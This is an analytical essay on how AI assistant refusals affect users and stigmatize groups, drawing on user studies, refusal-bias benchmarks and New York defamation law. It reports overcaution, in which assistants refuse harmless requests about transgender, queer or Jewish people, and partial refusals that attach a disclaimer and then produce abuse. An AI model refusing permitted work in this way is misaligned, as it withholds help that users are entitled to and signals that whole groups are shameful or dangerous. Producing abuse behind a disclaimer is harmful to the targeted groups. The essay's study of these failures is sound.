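Li and colleagues repeated their work with 262 requests, almost half of them new, on 13 of the models. They found nearly the same pattern (a correlation of 0.98), so their results were not an accident of which requests they picked. But they used only requests meant to be harmful, so they didn't measure how often assistants scold people who ask innocent questions. They also didn't ask any users how the replies felt.

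### What users say it feels like

For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked users about chatbot refusals, but only those in conversations where people sought mental health support. They surveyed 32 Americans who used chatbots this way and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Thirteen of the 32 users had met a refusal in such a conversation.

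One man was chatting with a chatbot about getting older and mentioned that a single drink now made him tired. The chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He felt infantilized, because he already knew he could see a doctor. He also began to wonder what the system would do with what he had told it, since it no longer seemed to be on his side. Another user asked about using a prayer in a ritual, and the chatbot said it couldn't break curses for her. She found deflections like this insulting.

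Neither reply criticized the user's morals. The man's chatbot gave its own inability as the reason, which should have been the kindest one. He was offended because the chatbot mistook a remark for a medical question and then told him what to do, which threatened his negative face. A third user said she felt shame both when a chatbot called her topic inappropriate and when it only said "I can't talk about that". So a refusal can hurt even if it avoids moral language or gives no reason.

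The users Tang and colleagues interviewed preferred refusals that referred to the system's limits. One liked the companion app Replika's message that it is "still learning how to talk about this topic". But the same user preferred a blunt refusal to a gentle change of subject. She had learned to recognize the gentle kind and felt it hid what was going on. With a blunt refusal, she at least knew that something she said had triggered the system.

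The survey results were milder than those from the interviews. On a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, users rated the psychological effects of sample refusals at 3.64 on average, just below the midpoint, and professionals rated them at 4.07. The samples came mostly from news stories and complaints on Reddit, so they probably made refusals look worse than usual. People who volunteer for an interview about refusals may also have had unusually bad ones. Tang and colleagues therefore give good evidence of how a refusal can make someone feel insulted or watched, but not of how often this happens.

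### Whether blame is what users dislike

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 single-request comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users send a request to two models and vote for the better reply or declare a tie. He labelled 3,500 replies by hand and trained a smaller model to classify the rest, with 88% accuracy in a test. Ordinary replies won 36% of the time, refusals over a technical limitation 16%, and refusals on ethical grounds 8%. When the other model gave an ordinary reply, ethical refusals won only 4% of the time.

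Pasch suggests that ethical refusals do worse because users find them moralizing or patronizing. That may be part of the explanation, but his comparison can't separate the effect of a refusal's wording from the effect of the request, because he adjusted for whether the rival model also refused but not for what the user asked. His ethical category includes the reply "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that request" to a question about hacking a computer, though that reply contains no moral language. Users may also forgive a model that can't look up today's gold price more readily than one that won't tell a harmless joke when its rival does.

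Two of his other results make blame look less important. With other factors held equal, replies that raised an ethical concern but still answered won about 7 percentage points less often than ordinary replies, while ethical refusals won about 37 points less often. Users apparently mind a moral remark much less if they get what they asked for. Longer ethical refusals also won more often than short ones, perhaps because they had room for an explanation or an alternative.

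The ethical refusals won 7% of the time when OpenAI's moderation tool had not flagged the request, compared with 11% when it had. About 70% of them were replies to unflagged requests, such as requests for light-hearted jokes or questions about cheating in video games. Users may resent a refusal more when it wrongly implies that they meant harm, but they could also just be annoyed at not getting a harmless joke.

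People dislike refusals even when they can't be read as blame. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people in the United States rated 18 answers to general-knowledge questions. Depending on the group, the AI refused none, two or four of the questions. In some groups it explained that it had found too little information or conflicting information. Unexplained refusals scored only about 1.2 for satisfaction on a five-point scale. Adding a reason raised the score to 1.91 when the AI refused twice, but only to 1.41 when it refused four times, and that smaller increase could be due to chance.

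The assistant refused in these cases because it didn't know the answer, so the experiment can't show whether explanations also help when an assistant objects to a request. It does show that a low rating for a refusal isn't good evidence that the user felt judged. It also suggests that a good explanation works best when the assistant seldom refuses. *As an AI language model, I cannot* (2024), an earlier pair of experiments, similarly found that people preferred more informative refusals to brief ones without a reason.

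### When disapproval is fair

Some requests deserve disapproval. One of Li and colleagues' examples asks for a program that uses a person's race and gender to decide whether the police should shoot them. The model replied that such a program would be unethical and potentially discriminatory. If it had said only "I can't help with that", it would have treated the request like a request to open an unreadable file. By Anderson and Pildes's test, a person with the right attitudes would have a strong reason to object, so leaving out the objection could express indifference.

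But an assistant usually has very little information about who is asking. Most of the requests in that study came from a test set, and the researchers who sent them had no wish to hurt anyone. Blackburn's standard of evidence for accusing a group could also protect users from hasty accusations. In another example, a user asked for an insult aimed at a named character and said it was for a book. The model, Vicuna-13B, replied that insulting anyone went against its programming, without addressing the user's credible explanation.

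An assistant can also condemn a request without condemning the person who made it. Saying "A program like that would be unjust" leaves open the possibility that the user is a teacher preparing a class on discrimination, while saying "You are trying to get people killed" accuses the user of bad intent. Some developers have written rules against moralizing, but these rules need not stop an assistant from saying that something is wrong.

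Blunt criticism may not change anyone's mind, even if it is fair. Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, asked 158 people to imagine making a choice such as ordering a burger and fries, and had a chatbot correct them. A chatbot that told them what they should not do provoked more resistance than a polite one and made them less inclined to follow its advice, although people found the polite one dull. Choosing a meal is very different from committing a violent crime, so this is only weak evidence about refusals. Still, a developer who wants its assistant's disapproval to do some good should probably test how it affects users.

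Making refusals gentler has its own risks. If Replika's developer has permanently ruled out a topic, "still learning" may encourage the user to try again next week. If Magnus and colleagues are right that there is no regret behind a chatbot's apology, the apology may mislead a user who takes comfort from it. Sympathy can also go too far. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, had chatbots talk to simulated users who grew steadily more emotional and made excuses for bad behaviour. Some replies moralized rigidly, while others were so sympathetic that they blurred the line between understanding the user and excusing what the user had done. Because the users were simulated, the study can't show how real people would take these replies.

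A user's displeasure doesn't prove that a refusal wronged them. Participants in an experiment by Nahar and colleagues were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones. Nobody would conclude that the AI had wronged them by admitting it didn't know. Feelings about a refusal can also change. One user interviewed by Tang and colleagues was angry and sad when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later decided it had been right.

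A complaint is more convincing if it identifies a mistake in the reply. Someone annoyed at being refused the mayor's private number can't show that the assistant misjudged them. The man who mentioned that alcohol makes him tired can, because the conversation shows that he never asked for medical advice. His complaint would be more serious if the assistant made that mistake only with certain kinds of people.

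## What a refusal says about a protected trait

A refusal can insult people who took no part in the conversation. If the assistant in Case A declines to say whether an actor is gay, a gay man who sees a screenshot of the reply may feel that it was about him. He thinks the assistant treated being gay as something bad, whereas the user's complaint is that it called her nosy.

### Five messages about a trait

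An assistant's refusal can present a trait as shameful, dangerous, fragile or unmentionable, or it can show respect for people who have the trait. A refusal presents a trait as shameful if it implies that people should think less of someone who has it. For example, an assistant that won't "accuse" an actor of being gay implies that being gay is wrongdoing, like theft.

A refusal can also imply that a trait brings harm or indecency with it. In *Amplifying Trans and Nonbinary Voices*, Ungless, Dev and colleagues (2025) asked a model for a story about two transgender women. It replied that it wasn't supposed to write anything "sexually suggestive". The researchers hadn't asked for sexual content, so the model had apparently reacted to the characters being transgender.

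An assistant makes a trait seem fragile when it acts as if people who have it can't cope with ordinary treatment. Suppose a user wants a birthday card that teases his brother, who is blind, about his terrible taste in music. The assistant refuses, saying it doesn't make fun of disabled people. But the joke was about the brother's taste in music, and the assistant would have written the same card for most brothers.

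When a group has been told for generations to keep quiet about itself, refusing to discuss the trait its members share can easily suggest that the trait is shameful. People avoid some subjects without being ashamed of them, such as their salaries, but that distinction is harder to maintain for such a group. Ungless and colleagues surveyed 120 transgender and nonbinary Americans and held workshops with 20 experts from the same community. One survey respondent worried that an AI system's refusal to discuss transgender topics implies "they are taboo", and an expert said it makes transgender people "effectively nonexistent". These fears concern what refusals convey and don't show how often assistants refuse. In the researchers' own small test, only one of five models refused significantly more often when a request mentioned a transgender identity.

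The favourable message is clearest when someone asks for a demeaning joke, because declining can affirm that the people in the joke deserve better. The legal scholar Amy Sepinwall, quoted in Konnoth's *Discrimination Denials* (2024), similarly argues that a vendor who refuses to serve a customer's hateful ends doesn't offend against equality, because those ends themselves undermine it.

However, a refusal sends this message only if the assistant objects to the joke and not to its subject. "I'd rather not write something that makes Nigerians out to be stupid" sends it. "I can't joke about Nigerians" suggests that Nigerians are fragile, or perhaps just risky to mention. When Ungless and colleagues used a slur to ask a model for information about transgender people, it replied, "I am not comfortable discussing transgender people." The slur was the only objectionable part of the request, but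 the model expressed discomfort with the people. It could have explained that the word is a slur and then answered the question.

Who is joking also matters. *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (Taylor, DeVrio and colleagues, 2025) cites research on comedians which found that moderation systems suppress jokes by members of marginalized groups about their own lives. A Nigerian comedian who can't get help with a joke about her own mother's driving might reasonably feel that the assistant is protecting her from herself. Ungless and colleagues found a similar exchange in a public collection of chatbot conversations. A user said they had taken oestrogen for six months and didn't mind a certain slur, but the model kept repeating that the word was derogatory.

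### The argument that Case A stigmatizes

The gay man with the screenshot could set out his complaint as an argument:

1. The assistant declined because saying that the actor is gay would damage him.
2. A statement about someone damages him only if it attributes something discreditable to him.
3. So the assistant treats being gay as discreditable.

The conclusion is about how the assistant treats being gay. Even if the assistant can have beliefs and believes that being gay is perfectly fine, that wouldn't refute the conclusion. Under Anderson and Pildes's test, a person's reason for acting can express contempt even if they sincerely deny feeling any.

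The first premise is often false. An assistant may decline because it has no evidence, or because it leaves such matters to the people concerned, whether or not anyone would be harmed. But the premise is clearly true if the assistant says an answer would be "damaging". Users may also suspect it when the assistant gives no reason, because they have to infer one from context.

The second premise is the weak one. A true fact about someone can hurt them if the wrong people learn it, even if it isn't discreditable. A man whose lottery win is reported in a newspaper, for example, may have to deal with burglars and begging letters. A defender of the argument would have to show that being gay is different, in that the damage from disclosure depends on disgrace. Defamation law offers some support for that view, because courts held it for a long time.

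### False claims that someone is gay

Under a definition that New York courts use, a statement is defamatory if it exposes someone to hatred, shame, contempt or similar reactions, or gives "right-thinking persons" a bad opinion of him. Someone who sues over a spoken statement (slander) usually has to show that it cost him something of economic value. New York presumes such a loss for a few kinds of statement that it considers especially damaging. The four established kinds accuse someone of a serious crime, harm him in his trade or profession, say that he has a "loathsome disease", or call a woman unchaste. By 2012, several of the state's appeal courts had recognized a fifth kind, falsely saying that someone is gay.

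Mark Yonaty relied on this fifth category when he sued Jean Mincolla. She had passed on a rumour that he was gay or bisexual to a close family friend of his long-time girlfriend, hoping the girlfriend would hear it. He said the rumour ended the relationship but didn't claim any financial loss. In *Yonaty v Mincolla* (2012), the Third Department of New York's Appellate Division dismissed his case and rejected the fifth category. The judges held that the category rested on the "flawed premise" that being called lesbian, gay or bisexual is a disgrace. They added that it necessarily equated gay people with serious criminals.

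This supports the argument about Case A in one respect. The judges treated the presumption of damage as degrading in itself, even though it helped people who sued over false rumours and some of its supporters had meant no insult. An assistant relies on much the same presumption when it refuses to call anyone gay on the grounds that the statement is damaging.

An earlier court had defended the category by pointing to other people's attitudes, without calling anyone shameful. In *Matherson v. Marchello* (1984), the Second Department, another of New York's appeal courts, felt "constrained" to keep it because society was hostile to gay people and the law still penalized them, for example in immigration and military service. The judges said they couldn't ignore the probable social and economic harm of a false claim.

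The 2012 court gave two answers to this. The first was that times had changed, since New York had banned discrimination based on sexual orientation in 2002 and legalized same-sex marriage in 2011. That alone would leave open whether the 1984 judges had been right at the time. The second, more fundamental answer was that prejudice still existed but, in the words of a federal judge the court quoted, could not justify a ruling that puts gay people in the same class as criminals. The Second Department came to agree in 2020, as the *New York Appellate Digest* reports in *A False Imputation of Homosexuality Is Not Defamation Per Se* (2020). The plaintiff in that case alleged that a pastor had told about 300 church members that the plaintiff was gay and had looked at gay pornography on the church's computer.

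Neither court held that such rumours are harmless. Yonaty may well have lost his girlfriend because of one, and she needn't have thought being gay was shameful. She might have wanted a boyfriend who was attracted to women and doubted that he was. His case is therefore a counterexample to the second premise, since a statement can seriously harm someone without attributing anything discreditable to him.

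### Privacy without shame

Someone can accept everything in *Yonaty* and still think the assistant was right not to guess. Under the usual definition of defamation, a court that presumes calling a man gay harms his reputation is judging what right-thinking people would think of him. An assistant that keeps quiet to protect his privacy isn't making that judgment, and may only be protecting him from prejudiced people.

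That worry is reasonable. Same-sex relationships are a crime in more than 60 countries, according to *Build for Everyone* (2026), a report by the American LGBTQ advocacy group GLAAD. GLAAD warns that governments there could use information from AI systems to arrest people. In Ungless and colleagues' workshops, one expert described how a transgender person could miss a promotion, lose their job or be put in danger if someone revealed their former name. An assistant can take these dangers seriously without sharing the prejudice behind them, just as someone can hide a refugee without agreeing with the police. The *Yonaty* judges quoted the US Supreme Court's statement that gay people "are entitled to respect for their private lives", and used it to argue against the idea that being gay is shameful.

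This reply shows that the argument isn't a proof, but it only covers some refusals. It doesn't explain why an assistant would stay silent about an openly gay actor's sexuality, or refuse general questions such as which classic novels have gay characters, where there is nobody to expose. An assistant that readily guesses that other actors are straight could still argue that guessing someone is gay is more dangerous, but it couldn't also claim to treat everyone's private life the same way.

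The wording can help users tell these reasons apart. Each reply in this table could answer the question about the actor, but each suggests something different about being gay.

| Message | A reply that suggests it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Shameful | "I wouldn't make an allegation like that about anyone." | People make allegations about wrongdoing |
| Dangerous | "I can't produce sexual content." | The user asked about an orientation, not about sex |
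| Fragile | "Gay people could find your question upsetting." | It assumes that gay people can't bear an ordinary question |
| Unmentionable | "Let's keep this conversation appropriate." | Few people would say this about an actor's wife |
| Deserving of respect | "As far as I know he hasn't said, and I leave that up to him." | It treats the decision as his |

The last reply is respectful only if it is true, so it would be wrong for an actor who came out years ago.

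### Insulting people an act was not aimed at

Even so, the assistant wasn't talking to the man with the screenshot, so it isn't obvious how it could have insulted him. Bioethicists have argued about a similar problem since the 1990s. In a 1999 report for the Hastings Center, a bioethics research institute, Erik Parens and Adrienne Asch set out what they called the disability rights critique of prenatal testing. Part of the critique is that ending a pregnancy because a test shows the child would have a disability, such as Down syndrome, sends a hurtful message to people who live with that disability. The parents aren't addressing those people and may not be thinking about them.

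Asch thought the insult was letting a single trait stand in for a whole person. The parents wanted a child, then decided against this one because of the one thing they knew about it. People do something similar when they notice a man's wheelchair and take no further interest in him.

The philosopher James Lindemann Nelson doubted that such choices send messages. He argued that no shared convention gives ending a pregnancy a meaning, as conventions do for sentences. A couple who end a pregnancy because they don't want a fourth child aren't insulting everyone who was born fourth. Defenders of the critique answer that disabled people, unlike fourth-born children, have long been excluded from schools and jobs, which gives them a reason to hear an insult in an otherwise private choice.

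Allen Buchanan, another philosopher, argued that the parents' choice would express the belief that disabled people shouldn't exist only if the parents were acting on that belief or the choice made no sense without it. He thought neither was generally true, since parents may be worried about money or about whether they could cope. On his view, people can want to avoid a disability without thinking less of those who have it. Someone who gets a polio vaccination, for instance, isn't insulting polio survivors.

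Nelson's objection has less force against AI assistants than against parents. A refusal usually consists of sentences, often including a reason, so it has meaning without a special convention. The same company may also be responsible for millions of similar replies, whereas each couple makes its own decision for its own reasons. The gay man can therefore object to the screenshot as an example of how the assistant talks about people like him, without claiming that it was addressing him.

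Buchanan's question is harder to answer but more useful, because it can distinguish between refusals. Refusing to guess about a stranger's sexuality makes sense without any low opinion of gay people. Refusing to write about two transgender women because the story would be "sexually suggestive" makes very little sense unless one assumes that being transgender is indecent, though it could also be a malfunction. In a third case, a woman whose husband recently lost the use of his legs asks how couples in their situation have sex, and the assistant replies that the subject is inappropriate. If it says this to everyone who asks about sex, it is merely prudish. If it answers other couples, it implies that disabled people's sex lives are distasteful, and disabled people who never asked also have reason to mind.

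Buchanan's distinction between a trait and the people who have it is harder to apply to being gay than to disability. A man can regret losing the use of his legs without looking down on people in wheelchairs. But apart from other people's hostility, it is hard to say what there is to regret about being gay. An assistant that treats being gay as a misfortune therefore can't easily defend itself by saying it dislikes only the trait.

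Critics of prenatal testing also complained that it presents disability as a medical problem and ignores how stairs and employers contribute to it. Several experts in Ungless and colleagues' workshops similarly objected that AI systems could reduce being transgender to a medical condition. The assistant in Case C does this when it answers a request for a running plan by recommending a healthcare provider. Other transgender people could object to that reply even if it didn't bother the runner.

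### Refusing content and refusing people

A developer might say that its assistant objects only to certain content and has nothing against the people who want it. American businesses have used this defence when refusing to work on same-sex weddings. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that Lori Smith, a graphic designer in Colorado, had a free-speech right not to create websites for such weddings. The majority emphasized that she would gladly make other things for gay clients, as long as the content didn't conflict with her beliefs. The case concerned hypothetical refusals, because Smith hadn't turned any gay couple away.

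Konnoth, a law professor, calls this kind of reasoning "discrimination denial" and describes two versions of it. In the older version, businesses claimed to object to what gay people did, such as marrying each other, and not to gay people themselves. Courts understandably found this distinction hard to maintain, since a policy against same-sex weddings affects few straight couples. The newer version distinguishes access from content, holding that anyone may enter a shop but no customer can dictate what it stocks. Konnoth argues that this version fails too, and that telling gay people they haven't suffered discrimination harms them further by dismissing a real burden.

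In Konnoth's summary, the philosopher John Corvino argues that a baker may refuse to make a certain design if he refuses it to everyone, but may not sell a cake to one couple and refuse an identical cake to another because of the wedding at which they will eat it. Konnoth isn't sure that two such cakes are the same product. We identify a birth control pill more by what it does than by how it looks, and perhaps a wedding cake is likewise defined by its use. He admits that one could answer this doubt by identifying the pill by its chemistry.

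Corvino's line works well for many writing requests. Suppose an assistant writes a wedding toast for Anna and Tom, then refuses to write one for Anna and Maria. If the toasts would be identical except for a name, it has refused the couple. If it refuses to write a toast ridiculing the bride's religion, and would refuse this for any couple, it has refused a design. Case C falls on the same side of the line as Anna and Maria's toast, because the assistant gives other people training plans for ten kilometres and the runner wanted the same thing.

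An assistant would find it hard to argue that writing Anna and Maria's toast would make it a supporter of their marriage. Smith's supporters might say that this toast has a different message from the first, because it celebrates a marriage between women. The Supreme Court accepted that Smith's websites would involve her own speech. But wedding guests will attribute a toast to the person who gives it, not to the software that drafted it. Konnoth mentions a similar suggestion by New Mexico's highest court, in a 2013 case about a wedding photographer, that people may not attribute speech to a business that produces it for hire.

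Refusing a design can still demean people. Imagine an assistant that won't write about same-sex couples for anyone, including straight novelists. On Corvino's account, it hasn't turned anybody away for being gay. But gay users lose the stories they are most likely to want, and everyone who asks learns that the assistant considers such couples unfit to write about. An assistant that declines to write a demeaning joke is also refusing a design, and that refusal may express respect. Corvino's distinction is therefore a good test of whether an assistant has refused a person, but it can't show what the refusal implies about a trait. That depends on what is supposed to be wrong with the design.

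Elizabeth Sepper, another legal scholar cited by Konnoth, argues that a business communicates little or nothing by serving a customer, because people expect it to serve everyone. They don't assume that a florist approves of every marriage she supplies. That expectation arguably makes a refusal more noticeable. AI assistants do most of what people ask, so a user whose ordinary request is refused will look for what was unusual about it, and may find only the protected trait.

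### An image tool and "a queer person"

In an essay republished by Autostraddle, an online LGBTQ magazine, Ev Nichols described a 2024 case in which Microsoft Copilot, which made pictures with OpenAI's image model DALL-E 3, refused to make an image of "a queer person". Nichols added that "the news team at Nature" had noticed the same thing, probably referring to *The lost data*, an article by the journalist Sophia Chen published in *Nature Computational Science* on 24 September 2024. GLAAD cites that article for the finding that AI companies' safety filters had disproportionately removed LGBTQ content.

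The best defence of Case A doesn't work here. "A queer person" refers to nobody in particular, so Copilot had no one's privacy to protect and couldn't have exposed anyone to danger. More plausibly, it was avoiding an ugly stereotype, but it could have done that by drawing a better picture. On Corvino's account, Copilot refused a design rather than a user, since a straight user would presumably have received the same reply. But the design was simply a person with a certain trait, and Copilot would otherwise draw people.

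Nichols thinks the likely cause was the history of "queer" as a slur, although many people now use the word with pride to describe themselves. That is plausible. USC Viterbi's *Flagged for Being Queer* (2024) describes research in which language models routinely mislabelled such reclaimed slurs as harmful. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues also note in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (2024) that automated filters have a history of wrongly flagging content by and about marginalized people.

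The image model itself could draw queer people. Taylor and colleagues gave 13 queer artists access to DALL-E 3 through Microsoft's Azure service in February 2024. Two of the artists made collages from the prompt "a queer person", one with six images and the other with 18. They complained that nearly everyone in the pictures was young, thin and covered in rainbows. Since the model produced these images, a separate layer in Copilot seems to have caused the refusal Nichols met. Chance might also have played a part, because the artists found that DALL-E 3 could accept a prompt on one attempt and reject it on the next.

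The artists' records contain weak evidence of a wider problem. DALL-E 3's moderation rejected 401 of their 2,092 attempts. Taylor and colleagues found that "lgbtqia" and "female" were associated with rejection, and "male" with acceptance. But "banana" and "robot" were also associated with rejection, so some of these links probably reflect other content in the prompts. The researchers warn that this wasn't a comprehensive audit.

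Microsoft's tools also blocked terms unrelated to sexuality. 404 Media's *Et Tu, Bing?* reported that the company's image generator rejected "Julius Caesar" and "Marcus Aurelius" but accepted "Caesar" and "Aurelius". In 2024 Copilot blocked both "pro choice" and "pro life", according to Windows Report's *Microsoft is blocking Copilot prompts that generate inappropriate images*. Hostility towards Roman emperors is not a plausible reason for blocking their names. Because a crude filter is a credible explanation, Blackburn's standard doesn't allow us to conclude that the company was hostile towards queer people.

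But Roman emperors, like Nelson's fourth-born children, are not a group that people suffer for belonging to today, while queer people have often heard that they aren't fit to be seen. Copilot's treatment of "queer" as a forbidden word fits that history, and on Anderson and Pildes's account an act's public meaning depends partly on its history. Perhaps the fairest verdict is that the refusal sent a stigmatizing signal but probably didn't reflect a stigmatizing purpose, and that Microsoft was responsible for correcting it once people had pointed it out.

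Nichols compares blocking a word to the way some people withdraw from a conversation with a transgender acquaintance because they are afraid of saying the wrong thing. They mean no harm, and may even be trying to show respect, but the acquaintance finds that a trait has become a barrier. Similarly, a company that blocks a word to avoid giving offence can end up treating the people the word describes as fragile or unmentionable.

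The text of a standard refusal can make this worse. Copilot's message for blocked prompts warned users that further violations might lead to automatic suspension. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Scrambles To Block Copilot From Creating Nightmarish Images* reported that another time, Copilot refused to draw children with assault rifles because this was against its "ethical principles", and asked the user not to request anything that might "harm or offend others". That wording is reasonable for children with rifles, but in reply to a request for an image of a queer person, it would imply that such a person is offensive to look at.

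It isn't clear whether Copilot still refuses this prompt, as nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test. GLAAD argues that outsiders effectively can't tell whether problems found in 2024 persist in newer models, because companies disclose so little about their training data. This lack of disclosure is a good reason to doubt explanations of a refusal, but anyone can still rerun the prompt and count the results. Until someone does, the case is evidence about a Microsoft product in 2024 and shouldn't be used to describe today's image tools.

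An image tool that never refuses can still stigmatize people through the images it produces. *Exclusive Flux* (Vonderhaar, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of the image model Flux on 30 prompts, with 160 images for each. When the prompt asked for a romantic queer couple, 57.5% of the images showed a man and a woman. The phrase "same-sex couple" produced mostly pornographic images of heterosexual couples. Across all the prompts, 54% of the men in gay couples were partly or fully naked, compared with 15% of the heterosexual men. These images linked being gay with sex, much as the refusal to write about two transgender women linked being transgender with sex.

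## What unequal refusals say about groups

Two groups of researchers have found that AI models refuse more often when a request involves transgender people, but the findings have almost opposite implications. One group asked models to write abuse, and most of the models were more likely to decline if the target was transgender. Those refusals protect transgender people. The other group had a model sort photographs for users who described themselves in various ways, and it refused transgender users more often than men or women, which left the transgender users worse off.

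Selective refusal can depend on whom a request is about or on who makes it, and the difference matters. In Case B, the assistant tells a light-bulb joke about Germans but won't tell one about Nigerians, regardless of who the user is. In Case C, the request is about running, and the only unusual thing about it is that the user has said she is transgender.

### Four readings of the same gap

Suppose the assistant in Case B refuses 60% of requests for jokes about Nigerians and 10% of requests for jokes about Germans. At least four attitudes could explain that gap, and each would lead the assistant to treat other requests differently.

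| Reading | What it implies | What else the assistant would probably do |
|---|---|---|
| Nigerians are valued more | Insulting them is worse than insulting Germans | Refuse only jokes that insult Nigerians, and write about them warmly |
| Nigerians are fragile | They can't take a joke | Refuse affectionate jokes too, even for a Nigerian comedian |
| Nigerians are dangerous | They cause trouble, or mentioning them does | Hesitate over harmless requests, such as a history of Lagos |
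| Germans are fair game | Mocking them is acceptable | Tell jokes about Germans that it would refuse to tell about most other nationalities |

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. A refusal rate can't show which ones are, because it counts refusals regardless of the reason, but the assistant's other replies can help.

A developer might object that the two jokes aren't equally harmful. Racists have long used jokes about the supposed stupidity of Africans to justify treating them badly, and Germans have faced much less of this. On Anderson and Pildes's test, someone who respected both nationalities equally could take that history as a reason to be more careful with jokes about one of them, so equal respect doesn't always require equal refusal rates.

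But the assistant in Case B can't use this defence, because it gave a different reason. It said it would rather not stereotype people by nationality, right after stereotyping Germans. The user knows that the stated reason is false or at least incomplete, and has to guess the real one. The assistant could have declined both jokes, or explained that it was avoiding a particular racist stereotype. It could also have written a gentle joke about Nigeria's rivalry with Ghana over who makes the better jollof rice.

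### Hateful requests about different groups

Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, tested requests of the Case B type, although theirs were much nastier. They wrote 41 versions of each of 800 harmful requests, such as a request for a blog post arguing that some group doesn't deserve education or healthcare. Each version named a different group: five genders, five sexual orientations, ten religions and 21 nationalities. The versions were otherwise identical. They sent all 32,800 requests to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which they ran under two safety settings.

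Every model refused most often when the target was Jews or Muslims, and least often when it was Taoists. Refusal rates were also low for atheists and Christians. Among nationalities, Mexicans were always in the top three, while Americans, Canadians and the French were always near the bottom. Among sexual orientations, every model refused least often for heterosexuals. Of the five genders, transgender men and women had the most refusals from every model except GPT-4o, which showed no significant difference between genders. The study included Germans and Nigerians, but the researchers don't name either among the most or least refused nationalities, so it doesn't show that real assistants behave as the one in Case B does.

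The researchers also combined groups, as in "Mexican men". When they paired a group that models often refused to insult with one they seldom refused to insult, the refusal rate was usually close to that of the more protected group, apparently because a single word was enough to trigger refusals.

These rankings fit how often people attack each group in English better than they fit how vulnerable each group is. A model trained on many examples of antisemitism labelled as harmful should recognize more of it. Taoists are a small minority in most English-speaking countries, yet the models protected them least. If the frequency of attacks explains the rankings, the weaker protection for Taoists reflects a gap in the models' training and isn't evidence that anyone considers Taoists acceptable targets for insults.

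The refusals also differed in length. Among requests that a model refused for every group, Khorramrouz and Levy found that refusals about men were longer, on average, than refusals about other genders. GPT-4o's refusals averaged about 111 tokens (words or pieces of words) when the requests were about gender, but only 20 when they were about nationality. The researchers didn't analyse the content of the extra text. A longer refusal might show more consideration for the user, but it might also suggest that people need to be told why insulting men is wrong but not why insulting Mexicans is.

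Some replies added a disclaimer but still gave the user the abuse they asked for. Asked why Canadians shouldn't have important jobs in tech firms, one model said it didn't intend to perpetuate stereotypes, then wrote that Canadians may struggle to assert themselves. Khorramrouz and Levy call this a partial refusal. Their automated classifier recognized full refusals almost as well as human annotators did, scoring about 98 out of 100, but it scored only about 55 on partial refusals and on plain compliance. Differences between groups in how often models added disclaimers are therefore much less reliable than differences in how often they refused outright.

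When an assistant refuses hateful requests about some groups more often than others, the obvious remedy is to refuse more often. A model that won't write propaganda against Jews shouldn't write it against Taoists either. When the request is for a mild joke, the refusal is more likely to be the mistake. Equal refusal rates aren't a sensible goal in themselves, because an assistant could achieve them by refusing every request about every nationality.

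### Harmless requests about the same groups

A model that refuses to insult a group may be protecting its members, or it may be avoiding any mention of them. How it responds to harmless requests about the group can show which. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured refusals of harmful and harmless prompts separately in 21 models whose weights anyone can download. Some prompts came from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written remarks about minority groups. Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, refused 8.6% of the harmless ToxiGen prompts overall, but 16.3% of those about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos.

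In one prompt, the writer expressed love for their people and pride in being Jewish. Llama 3 8B replied that it couldn't provide a response that might be seen as discriminatory or offensive. The message contained nothing to protect Jewish people from, so placing a higher value on Jewish people doesn't explain the refusal. A Jewish user could reasonably take it to mean that mentioning their identity is offensive. But the problem depends heavily on the kind of prompt. Llama 3.1 8B refused only 0.5% of harmless prompts taken from Wikipedia.

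Hasan and Biswas also point out that overall refusal rates can differ between groups solely because of which prompts were chosen. Suppose a model refuses 90% of hateful prompts and 10% of harmless ones, regardless of the group they are about. If 80% of the test prompts about one group are hateful, but only 20% of those about another are, the model will refuse 74% of the prompts about the first group and 26% of those about the second, a gap of 48 points. Hasan and Biswas corrected for this by calculating what each rate would be if every group had the same mix of hateful and harmless prompts. In their data the correction was about two percentage points at most, but it could be large in a carelessly assembled test.

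They conclude that models protect disabled people less well than racial and religious groups. For example, a DeepSeek model, asked to choose three words for mentally ill people from two insulting lists, chose "pathetic/pathetic/hopeless". Airavata, a small Indian model, produced harmful content in reply to 9% of the hateful prompts about mental disability. But most of the differences between groups were tiny. In Llama 3.1 8B, the rate ranged from 0.04% for prompts about Muslims to 0.20% for prompts about women. Its overall rate rose from 0.11% to 1.12% when a different AI model judged the same replies, so the results depended more on the judge than on the group. The two judges agreed closely on refusals of harmless prompts, which makes the finding about Jewish people more trustworthy.

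Filters can misjudge harmless questions too. In *Identifying Features Associated with Bias Against 93 Stigmatized Groups in Language Models*, Gueorguieva and Caliskan (2026) ran 10,360 questions through filters from Meta, Mistral and IBM. The questions were about everyday decisions, such as whether to hire a job candidate who has HIV, and were designed to elicit biased answers from models. They covered 93 stigmatized groups, many of which have no legal protection.

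Meta's filter, Llama Guard, flagged 7.6% of the questions as unsafe, but only 44 questions for hate. Mistral's filter flagged 23.5%, about a quarter of those for hate and discrimination. IBM's flagged 31.9% as harmful in general, but less than 1% when the researchers set it to look for social bias. Gueorguieva and Caliskan take this as a failure to detect the bias in the questions. That seems a little harsh, since an employer who asks whether to hire someone with HIV hasn't said anything hateful, and the best reply is that HIV is no reason not to hire them.

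The categories under which the filters did flag the questions are more troubling. Llama Guard put a question about someone who has had sex for money under sex crimes, although the question was about an ordinary social situation and the person might have been a victim or have broken no law. If a service blocked the question and displayed that category, it would be telling the user that such a person is a criminal. The interpretation that the group is dangerous fits this evidence best, at least as a description of the message.

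The models' answers gave a similar impression. They were biased 60% of the time when the question involved a group that people tend to see as threatening, such as gang members, compared with 11% for groups defined by traits such as race or old age. Developers may have worked hardest on legally protected traits, as the researchers suggest, and left others with less protection.

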